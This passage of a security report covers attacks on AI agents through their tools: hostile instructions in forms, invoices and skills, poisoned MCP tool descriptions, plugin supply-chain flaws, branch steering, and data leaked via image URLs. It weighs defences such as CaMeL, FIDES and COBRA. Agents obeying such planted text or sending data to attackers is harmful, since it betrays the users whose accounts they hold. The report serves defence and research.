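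Models that write code sometimes invent package names, and attackers can register those names and wait for somebody to install the packages. The malware is ordinary, but the model's mistake creates the opportunity to spread it.

Some attacks involve neither a malicious package nor a dishonest provider. In ForcedLeak, the attacker typed instructions into a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry, the agent looked up confidential records and sent them out in an image URL. Help Net Security lists this among real incidents but names no victim, so it is better evidence that the method works than that criminals use it. Such attacks are much better examples of a distinct class than `postmark-mcp` is.

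The record may understate how often attackers use instructions alone, because it omits attacks that nobody detects. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the strongest detector designed for skills caught 98.4% of skills with injected code but did far worse on those with injected instructions. Instructions also leave fewer traces on the machine.

But attackers who want to steal passwords, for example, also have a good reason to prefer code, because it seems to work more often than instructions. Guo and colleagues generated thousands of malicious skills and ran them with an agent in a sandbox. The intended harm occurred with 94.5% of the skills that used injected code, 75.8% of those that relied on instructions, and 62.5% of those whose instructions were hidden, for example in invisible characters. These rates come from one automated test and may differ for other agents.

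That preference could change if skill registries get better at catching malicious code, because attackers may then accept the lower success rate of written instructions. Help Net Security reports a similar shift among package registries, with attackers moving from well-defended ones to those with weaker safeguards.

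## Which protections for ordinary software work for tools that a model uses?

Attacks on agents' tools still rely mostly on malicious code and fake installers, so the protections developers already use for packages should stop some of these attacks. How much each protection helps depends on whether the tool is a local MCP server, a remote one or a skill.

| Protection | Local MCP server | Remote MCP server | Skill | What it misses |
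|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Fixes the program's files | Fixes the address and the approved descriptions, but not the program | Fixes the skill's files | Fresh output and linked web pages |
| Signatures and provenance | Can show who built the program, and from what source | A secure connection shows who controls the address | Can show who published the files | A dishonest publisher, or a stolen account |
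| Inventory | Lists the program, its version and its components | Lists the address and owner, but not the components | Lists the files and their version | Flaws that nobody has announced |
| Marketplace review | Reviewers can read and run the code | Reviewers can only test the answers | Reviewers can read the text, but can't be sure of its effect | Later changes and hidden triggers |
| Sandboxing | Limits the program's access to files and the network | Has no effect on the provider's code | Has to contain the whole agent | Text that leads the agent to misuse another tool |
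| Narrow permissions | Limit what the program can do with the user's accounts | Limit what the provider can do with the user's accounts | Limit what the agent can do while following the skill | Harmful actions that the permissions allow |

### What a user can pin

A user who connects a weather tool can lock several parts of it in advance so that they don't change later. If the server runs locally, the most important part is the package. The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry accepts container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. MCP's *Package Types* allows a registry entry to name an image by a tag or by a digest, which is a hash of the image's contents. A tag can later point to a different image, so the entry locks the program only if the publisher chose a digest.

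A host program can also store a hash of the tool's description and input schema, even for a remote server. The schema needs the same protection as the description. If a weather tool starts to require the user's home address as well as a city, the agent may supply the address.

Pinning a remote server's address gives much less protection. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) points out that a provider can change what its server returns without changing the plug-in's source code, so the change triggers no review or automated tests.

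Nobody can pin the weather report, because today's temperature did not exist when the user approved the tool. An output schema can fix the report's form but may do little to restrict its content. In the Model Context Protocol specification's weather example, the schema requires a number for the temperature and a string for the conditions, and that string could be "Partly cloudy" or a paragraph of instructions. The specification also recommends that tools return a second copy of structured results as plain text, for older software. If a host checks only the structured copy but passes the plain text to the model, the model reads unchecked text.

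### Plugin4Shell

Pinning can also fail because a program implements it incorrectly. Many plugins for coding agents come from repositories in git, the system most programmers use to track changes to source code. Git gives each saved state of a project, called a commit, an identifier computed by hashing. A marketplace can review a plugin at one commit and record the identifier, and agents should then install exactly the files that were reviewed.

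In September 2026 AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit from git but never checked that the files they received came from it. Somebody who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in git to supply different files. The agent would then run unreviewed code with all of the user's permissions. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell and built working demonstrations against all four agents.

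An attacker could publish a useful plugin and alter it later, or take over somebody else's repository. AIR says it has found 925 skills in use whose repositories had been taken over, affecting 134,000 agents. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the substituted files could therefore reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without any action on their part.

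AIR told the four companies about the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code, and OpenAI in version 0.146.0 of Codex. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 18 September. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its own platform blocks the attack, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. AIR answered that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere. Google had deprecated Gemini CLI and told users to move to its Antigravity product, so existing copies of Gemini CLI will stay vulnerable.

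A marketplace can't fix the flaw alone, because the agent fetches the files. It could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but AIR notes that this would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support. This restriction also wouldn't help users of Gemini CLI, which has a different version of the flaw.

AIR sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR's claim that it was the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem is harder to accept, since MCPoison had already bypassed Cursor's approvals in 2025. Plugin4Shell is also not specific to language models, because any installer that fetched files without comparing them with the recorded hash would have the same weakness. The remedy, also an old one, is to compare the commit that arrived with the one requested and refuse to run the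 plugin if they differ.

### Signed and versioned tool definitions

Under the July 2026 specification, a tool's definition can contain a name, a title, a description, icons, input and output schemas, and annotations about its behaviour. The specification lists no field for a version, hash or signature. Hosts must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server that sent them.

A server that changes its tools should notify any host that has subscribed to such notices, but a hostile server can choose not to. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list of tools is no longer allowed to differ between connections. It can still depend on the user's permissions, so two users with the same permissions should get the same list at any given time. By comparing hashes of their lists, they could expose a server that sends a poisoned description to only one of them,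 but the specification does not provide for such a comparison.

In 2025 Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which adds signatures and versions. A scheme of this kind works as follows:

1. The provider gives the tool's definition a version number, lists the permissions the tool needs, and signs all of it with a private key.
2. The host program checks the signature with the provider's public key before it shows the tool to the user.
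3. If the user approves the tool, the host stores the approved version.
4. If the definition changes, the provider has to issue and sign a new version, and the host asks the user again.

A stored hash already shows that a description has changed, and a signature would also show who changed it. For example, someone who bought one of the abandoned hostnames that OX Security found could answer agents' requests but could not sign a new definition without the original provider's key. Versions would also let a reviewer approve an exact text, and a user could then confirm that their server had sent that text.

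A dishonest provider can sign a poisoned description. ETDI's signatures also cover only the weather tool's definition, not its reports. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) goes further, recommending that organisations using the protocol sign sensitive messages and add an expiry time and replay protection so that nobody can reuse old ones.

The maintainers of Model Context Protocol have not settled these questions. The protocol's security group has responsibilities that include signed proof of a server's identity. It also has to consider whether a change after approval should count as a new version, a reason to ask the user again, or a security incident.

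### What registries and marketplaces check

The official MCP registry, which is still in preview, mainly checks that publishers control the names they use, through a GitHub account or a web domain. A listing therefore gives little information about the tool itself. The registry leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and to marketplaces that build on its listings. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive", because the maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. When Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the registry, it described the listings as self-reported and expected marketplaces to choose among them for their own users.

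Publishers can't change a version's registry entry once it is public, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Reviewers therefore have a reliable history of the entry, but not of the tool definitions, which the registry does not store.

The name checks have also failed. For a container image, the registry looks for a label inside the image that repeats the server's name, which shows that the image's owner agreed to the listing. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, versions of the registry software before 1.7.9 skipped this check and accepted the entry when the service hosting the image was refusing requests because it had received too many. A publisher could then list somebody else's image under their own name. As with Plugin4Shell, the protection was sound, but the software did not always apply it.

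Other marketplaces can be stricter. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that 9 of the 11 MCP registries the company tried accepted its malicious test entry. The software company Stacklok sets more demanding criteria for its own registry. Its *Registry criteria* combines automated checks with manual reviews, accepts only certain open-source licences, and separates "Verified" servers from experimental and community ones. Stacklok repeats the automated checks regularly, which could catch some tools that change after approval. But its thresholds also include stars, and Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its weaknesses.

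### Inventories and unannounced flaws

The NSA advises organisations to keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool they use, with versions, patch history and known security problems. It also recommends regularly scanning the local network for unauthorised servers. These scans are particularly useful for agents because they sometimes install a specific server that nobody asked them to use, as in the sessions that Glow Labs examined.

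An organisation can record a remote server's address and owner, but usually not the software the server runs. If the provider uses a vulnerable library, its customers depend on the provider to notice. Customers of ordinary web APIs have the same problem. An inventory of skills should also include any web pages the skills tell the agent to consult, since AIR's experiment changed only such a page.

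Even a complete inventory is of little use against a flaw that nobody has announced. Pillar Security found one in OpenCode, a popular coding agent. A malicious remote MCP server could run code on a developer's Windows machine while OpenCode was logging in to the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, fixed the flaw in September without publishing a warning or obtaining a CVE, the number that identifies a publicly known vulnerability. Security scanners look for these numbers, so they would not flag a vulnerable copy of OpenCode.

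### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox restricts a local MCP server just as it restricts any other program. The NSA recommends using the operating system's controls to limit each tool's access to files and networks. It also suggests sending outgoing connections through a proxy that allows only listed addresses. A company could let a local weather server contact the weather company and nothing else. If the server contained code to steal passwords, that code could not read them or send them to the attacker.

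Sandboxing a tool's server doesn't restrict the text that the server returns. When a developer sandboxes an ordinary program, the sandbox also contains the program's libraries. But a sandboxed weather server passes its report to a model outside the sandbox, and that model may be able to use the user's mailbox.

A skill that contains only instructions has no program to isolate, so a sandbox has to contain the whole agent. An agent is harder to restrict tightly, because a coding agent needs access to the user's project and often to the internet. Some agents also have no boundary between themselves and their plugins. In OpenClaw, plugins run inside the agent's own process, and GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) records that OpenClaw treats them as trusted code.

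Narrow permissions limit the damage even when the model follows a malicious instruction. The NSA gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which could leak data from private repositories because users had granted it access to all their repositories. A credential limited to public repositories would prevent such a leak.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says that a server must not pass the access token it receives on to another service, which might wrongly assume the token was already validated. But the NSA points out that authorisation is optional in MCP and that the protocol does not require tokens to expire. The agency recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that a weather tool with public data stays apart from health records. These groupings need checking later because a tool's use can change. In one of the NSA's examples, a developer sets up a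 simple weather server with no restrictions, and someone later repurposes it to process information about users at the location.

Permissions can't prevent an agent from misusing access that it needs. An agent that is allowed to send email can send it to the wrong person. The NSA therefore advises treating every tool's output as untrusted, even when the tool has passed a review, and filtering it before the next step. One filter it suggests is a scan for disallowed keywords, which attackers can get around by rewording.

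### The dispute over MCP's local interface

In April 2026 OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly about who is responsible for making local MCP servers safe. The dispute concerned stdio, the interface a host program uses to start a local server and exchange text with it. To start a weather server, for example, the host gives the operating system a command that runs the weather program. The official MCP software kits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the host gets an error, but only after the command has run.

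OX called this a critical flaw in the design of MCP. It reported that the flaw affected software with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers, and said it had run commands on six live services. OX argued that Anthropic could protect all the software built on its kits at once, whereas tens of thousands of developers would not each find and fix the problem. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists the four changes that OX wanted:

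- The kits would run only commands declared in a manifest, a file that describes the server.
- They would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to turn on an explicit "dangerous mode" before using commands with changeable parts.
- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

Anthropic declined to change the design and described the behaviour as expected. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic told OX that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", meaning the configuration file that names the server. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to say that developers are responsible for securing their code. The Model Context Protocol project's own policy gives a more basic reason for not treating such cases as vulnerabilities,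 which is that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run".

OX's large numbers exaggerate the danger. OX acknowledges in its technical article that the risk arises when outside input reaches the command, so a program that always starts the same weather server is not exposed in this way. Download counts don't show how many programs accept such input.

Anthropic's argument is convincing for people who install an MCP server on their own computer. They have asked to run a program, and a malicious program could do harm even if the kit had checked the command that started it. The argument is much weaker for a website that lets visitors set up MCP servers. The visitor chooses the command, but it runs on the website's machine, so the visitor's permission doesn't protect the website's owner. OX Security demonstrated this on a live service run by Letta AI,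 a company that hosts agents.

User permission also failed in Windsurf, a programming assistant. OX showed that instructions from an attacker's website could lead Windsurf to add a malicious server to its own configuration without showing the user the change. OX listed five coding programs as vulnerable, but Windsurf was the only one where the attack needed no action by the user.

The website developers made a mistake by letting strangers choose commands. SQL injection also comes from mistakes by individual developers, and safer defaults have made those mistakes easier to avoid. The "dangerous mode" would be a similar default. In OX's example, a developer would have to write one extra line of code before exposing the command to outside input. A list of permitted programs would be less reliable. OX got past the list in Flowise, a tool for building agents, by misusing a program on it. None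 of these changes would make a malicious server safe once a user had approved it.

### Who is responsible?

Anomaly, which makes OpenCode, took a position similar to Anthropic's. It told Pillar Security that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", although it fixed the flaw anyway. This reasoning fits a local server, since the user has chosen to run its code, but the flaw involved a remote server. Someone who connects to a remote weather service agrees to receive its reports, not to let it run programs on their computer. The maker of the host program should prevent that, whoever runs the server.

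It makes sense to assign each remaining duty to whoever can carry it out. The host program fetches plugins and receives tool descriptions, so its maker has to build in a check that both match what the user approved. Providers have to protect their servers and publishing accounts. Marketplaces can remove a malicious tool for all their users at once, but they can't repair copies already installed. The maintainers of MCP could add versions and signatures to tool definitions so everyone could check the same text.

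The NSA's guidance leaves much of the work of securing MCP to the organisations that use it. According to the guidance, the protocol's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". A company that connects both a weather service and a mailbox to an agent is usually the only party that knows the agent has both, so the company has to decide whether the agent needs them at the same time.

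## Can a system be built that does not have to trust what its tools say?

Some jobs require both outside text and a powerful tool. An agent that pays invoices, for example, has to read documents written by strangers and be able to send money. Suppose a small business asks its agent to pay a printing company's invoice, which arrives through an outside billing service. If the service is hostile, it could add an instruction to the invoice, change the account number or raise the amount.

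Engineers can try to protect such an agent by making the model better at ignoring hostile text, or by assuming that the model will sometimes fail to ignore it and limiting the harm it can cause.

### Training models and filtering text

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions and determines which one the model should obey when they conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks the developer's system prompt first, followed by the user's saved settings and then the user's messages. Tool outputs come last and have no authority to give instructions. The model trains on pairs of responses to conflicting instructions and learns to prefer the response that obeys the higher-ranked source.

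If tool text appeared only in attacks, the model might learn to treat all tool text as hostile, including harmless text such as a weather report. The training data therefore include harmless tool text in 70% of the examples where the conflict does not involve that text.

Models can also learn to refuse too often. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, tried to avoid this when they trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions, generating new attacks during training. The model's average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and it became more helpful on general safety tests.

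Filters change the text instead of the model. Qu and colleagues describe PromptArmor, which uses a separate language model to find and delete injected instructions before the agent reads the text. The filter has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can write instructions for it too. A host program can instead leave the text in place and label it as untrusted. Han (2026) found in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* that labelling text by the channel it arrived through made models much better at recognising malicious content. Han also counts refusals by the model separately from actions that the agent program blocked, because a developer can't tell from a single attack success rate whether the model or the program needs work.

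Attackers who know which training method or filter they face, and can adapt to it, get past most of these defences, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

OpenAI now improves its models using an adaptive attacker called GPT‑Red, a model trained to attack the company's other models (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). It sends a prompt, reads the response and tries again, dropping attacks that fail and developing those that work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI says its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests, while its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT‑Red. Even the best current models occasionally fail.

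### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) pursues the second aim. It builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a message to a colleague called Bob:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but no outside data. It writes a short program that reads the messages in a channel, finds Bob's email address in them and sends him "Meeting at 3pm".
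2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the call, its arguments and these records, then allows or refuses it.

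Suppose somebody posts an instruction in the channel to forward the user's files to a stranger. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot forward anything, and the program contains no step for forwarding files. The structure of the command is fixed before outside text fills in the values, as in a parameterised query.

The attacker can still influence what goes into those gaps. A hostile message might cause the quarantined model to return a stranger's address as Bob's, and the program would then send the meeting notice to the stranger. CaMeL needs its records and policies to catch this. For example, a policy might block sending to any address that came from an untrusted message.

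CaMeL applies its policies when the program reaches each call. CaMeLoT, its 2026 successor, adds a check before the program starts. It turns the program into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker, a tool that explores every path through the diagram. One of its sample rules covers payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that depends on untrusted data. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount depends on such data. If a program breaks the rule, the checker returns the offending path, and the planning model can repair the program before the agent calls any tools. The checker treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

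### FIDES puts labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, a system that chooses its actions one at a time instead of writing a whole program first. FIDES relies on information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that labels data and works out the label of anything derived from it.

An integrity label is either T for trusted or U for untrusted. Combining the two always gives the less trusted label:

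T ⊔ U = U

A summary based on the user's request and a web page is therefore untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read something. If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks these labels against two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data led to the decision. It may send information out only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. Developers can apply either rule or both to a given tool, and can require particular arguments to be trusted.

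Under these rules, an ordinary agent could no longer take consequential actions after reading one untrusted web page, because everything its model wrote from then on would be untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the page in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

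A developer can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker might make that answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into it, so a policy may let the planning model act on the answer.

The labels don't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent contacts a courier only when an invoice exceeds €1,000, the courier learns something about the invoice without receiving any of its text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) notes that FIDES deliberately leaves this gap, and the CaMeL paper demonstrates similar leaks in CaMeL itself.

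### Paying an invoice

The owner of the small business tells the agent, "Pay the October invoice from Harbour Printing." The printer's bank account is already in the firm's contacts, which only the owner can edit. The invoice is for €480 and lists a different account number. It also contains an instruction for the agent to email the firm's bank statements to the sender.

The owner's request is trusted, as are the printer's name and the saved account. Everything on the invoice is untrusted, including the amount. Suppose that the host program's policy blocks payments to an untrusted account but sends an untrusted amount to the owner for approval. The agent could propose any of these calls:

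| Proposed call | Decision to act | Payee | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the October invoice | Trusted | None | None | Allowed, because it changes nothing |
| Pay the saved account a sum that the owner gave in the request | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Allowed |
| Pay the saved account the sum on the invoice | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Sent for approval |
| Pay the account on the invoice | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Blocked |
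| Pay any account after the planning model has read the invoice itself | Untrusted | Either | Either | Blocked |
| Email the bank statements to the sender | Untrusted | None | None | Blocked, because the sender may not read them |

In the third row, the plan refers to the invoice amount, but the planning model hasn't received the number. The quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter passes it to the payment tool with its label. CaMeLoT's sample rule is stricter and would reject this payment. Under CaMeL, the agent would never propose the email in the last row, because nothing in the owner's request calls for it.

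The fifth row shows why it matters whether the planning model reads the invoice. If it does, hostile text may have influenced every later decision, so the policy blocks even a payment to the right account. Costa and colleagues found that such blocking accounted for many failures in a banking test, on tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. They regard those failures as correct behaviour.

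If the printer really has changed banks, the fourth row blocks a legitimate payment. The owner would then have to confirm the new account another way, such as by phone, and update the contacts.

The owner could also authorise payments of up to €500 in advance, so that the host program could check a €480 invoice against that limit and pay it without asking. But if the billing service raised the amount to €499, the agent would pay that too. The label records where the number came from and the limit caps the loss, but neither ensures that the amount is correct.

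### Security, task success and cost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office programs, with attacks planted in the data. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

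In Costa and colleagues' experiment, 152 planted attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. FIDES with its policy checks turned off allowed 21, because the planning model could open untrusted variables and continue. With the checks on, none succeeded. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that altered only the text of an answer, so a misleading summary could still reach the user.

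The checks made the agents less useful. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered part of what the ordinary agent lost, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most of the necessary tools in an untrusted context. GPT-4o also made mistakes with the variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, used them better and raised FIDES's score in travel from 41% to 68%.

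These attacks came from a fixed set, and such tests had already overstated how well filters and training work. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a related system that checks every tool call against rules. A language model writes and updates those rules, so the attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that the rules should permit. They tested it on part of AgentDojo, using an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

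Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%, perhaps because its milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The evidence is encouraging but weak, since the researchers tried only one attack design on one small model and work for a company that builds its products on this approach.

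### When the plan depends on the data

A planning model that can't read outside data can't follow instructions found there, even if the user wants it to. In AgentDojo, the right sequence of actions depends on the data in about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but only 5% of office tasks. For some of these tasks, a yes-or-no answer about the data is enough to choose the next action. If a user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar when an email requests one, a quarantined model can report whether there is a request and then extract the date. A request to "do everything on my to-do list" is much harder, because the list could contain anything.

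Agents that operate a computer through its screen face this problem all the time, since they don't know what the next page will look like. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance with a branch for each situation it could foresee. One branch might close a cookie notice, and another might continue if no notice appeared. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo. About half of each program was alternatives that a given run never used. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

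### Steering a permitted choice

A plan with branches also lets an attacker influence which branch the agent follows. Suppose the owner has told the agent to pay overdue invoices immediately from a reserve account and to schedule the others for the end of the month. A hostile billing service can mark every invoice as overdue, and the agent will then pay them all immediately from the reserve account. The service has added no instruction, and the agent has stayed within its plan.

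Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already had a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of these attacks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one that planned first, so a fixed plan gave little protection on its own.

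The COBRA system attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads any outside data. A branch for paying an invoice might allow only one type of request, to one bank's website, up to a maximum amount. Software between the agent and the network then checks each web request and MCP call against the current branch's limits. The check has to happen there because a click alone doesn't show whether it will open a menu or transfer money.

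COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the benchmark and wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless cases. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks a limit in force, so a payment within the limits would not count even if a false "overdue" notice caused it. The 0% attack success rate therefore shows that COBRA enforces its limits, but it doesn't show that the agent always chooses the right branch.

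Limits can also be too coarse. In a test on copies of GitLab and Reddit, COBRA was first given only a list of the websites the agent was allowed to contact. All 14 attacks that misused another function of an allowed site succeeded. They failed once COBRA had a list of each site's operations, but many websites don't publish one.

The protection again reduced the number of tasks completed. With Claude Sonnet 5 both planning and reading the screen, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks in up to five attempts, while an ordinary agent using the same model completed 51.0%. COBRA's model calls in this setup cost about $0.63 per task. Using GPT-5 to plan and a small local model to read the screen cost $0.33 per task and gave a similar success rate of 36.8%.

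### Commands and judgments

Qu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which outside text can mislead an agent. The agent may mistake data for a command, as when it obeys the line about bank statements. Or it may recognize the text as data and still let it distort a decision. For example, an agent might give a research paper a better review because the text describes it as the best work in its field, even though the text contains no instruction.

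For the second case, they propose a condition called judgment integrity. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the data and *J* the agent's decision. An attacker adds some material *δ* that should make no difference to the right answer. The agent's judgment is sound if

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

for every such *δ*. By their assessment, CaMeL fully prevents data from acting as a command and controls where data may flow, but does nothing for judgment. Isolation can't solve the problem, because the agent has to read the paper in order to review it.

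Suppose the owner asks the agent which of three printing firms to use, and one firm's quote describes the firm as the industry's most trusted partner. If that phrase changes the agent's choice, judgment integrity has failed, even though the later payment may satisfy every label and limit.

A false price is a different problem because it changes the evidence itself, so even a perfect reader of the three quotations would choose differently. An agent could satisfy the condition and still overpay because a supplier lied. As with a false temperature, the remedy is to check against an independent source, such as the owner's purchase order.

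### Isolation between tools

FIDES and CaMeL protect an agent from hostile data that passes through honest tools. Their threat model treats the tools as trusted, so it leaves out tool poisoning. A planning model that never sees an invoice still reads tool descriptions before it plans. If the billing service states in its description that all payments must go through a particular account, the planning model reads that text, even though the design is supposed to keep outside text away from it.

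COBRA pins the tool descriptions the user has approved, and its limits on individual calls give some protection if an approved description is malicious. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tools, COBRA blocked all 1,210 attacks that changed which tool the agent called or what it sent. In the other 13 cases, the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one, but the server did something different with it. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that no check on the agent's side can detect this.

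A host program can also keep text from different providers' tools apart. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that a tool should add to what an agent can do without taking over how it decides. The host could give each provider's descriptions and results to a separate model that has access only to that provider's tools. Invariant Labs' adding tool could no longer redirect the user's email, because the model writing the email would never have read the adding tool's description.

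The planning model would still need to know which tools exist. The maker of the host program could write short descriptions for it, but this would take work for every new tool and give up some of the convenience of MCP. The host would also have to track data as it moved between models, and keep the labels on any notes the agent saved for later conversations.

### Asking the user

When a policy can't allow a call, the host program can ask the user. This keeps the agent useful, but the protection then depends on the user paying attention.

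Information-flow control can reduce the number of approval requests. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals different agents needed on the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48, and FIDES, which uses information-flow control, needed 19.

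Prudentia, an agent that builds on FIDES, gives the planning model the policies so that it can look for a route that needs no approval. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 and completed 75.7%. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But a mistake in that one decision matters more, because if the user overlooks an eleventh instruction in the email, the system will trust that instruction too.

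The experiment used no real users. Instead, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every harmful one, and their claim that no attack succeeds depends partly on this assumption. They also cite research from 2011 and 2016 suggesting that people who often see security prompts start to approve them without much thought. The evidence from agents in use is indirect but not reassuring. In most of the Codex sessions that passed through Liu and colleagues' decoy routers, the agent never asked for approval. Those users may be unusually careless, since they had chosen poorly protected routers, and we can't tell from their sessions how closely other people read the requests they receive.

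The wording of a request affects what even a careful user can notice. "Pay Harbour Printing €480?" looks routine. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where each value came from, so the owner would see that the account is from the firm's contacts and the amount is from the invoice. The host could also show that the previous invoice was for €310.

If a plan needs a critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for the value, instead of a yes or no, before it reads any outside data. If the owner remembers agreeing to pay €310, they will enter that, and the false invoice will have no effect. But an owner who doesn't remember may open the invoice and copy €480 from it, and COBRA will then treat that number as trusted.
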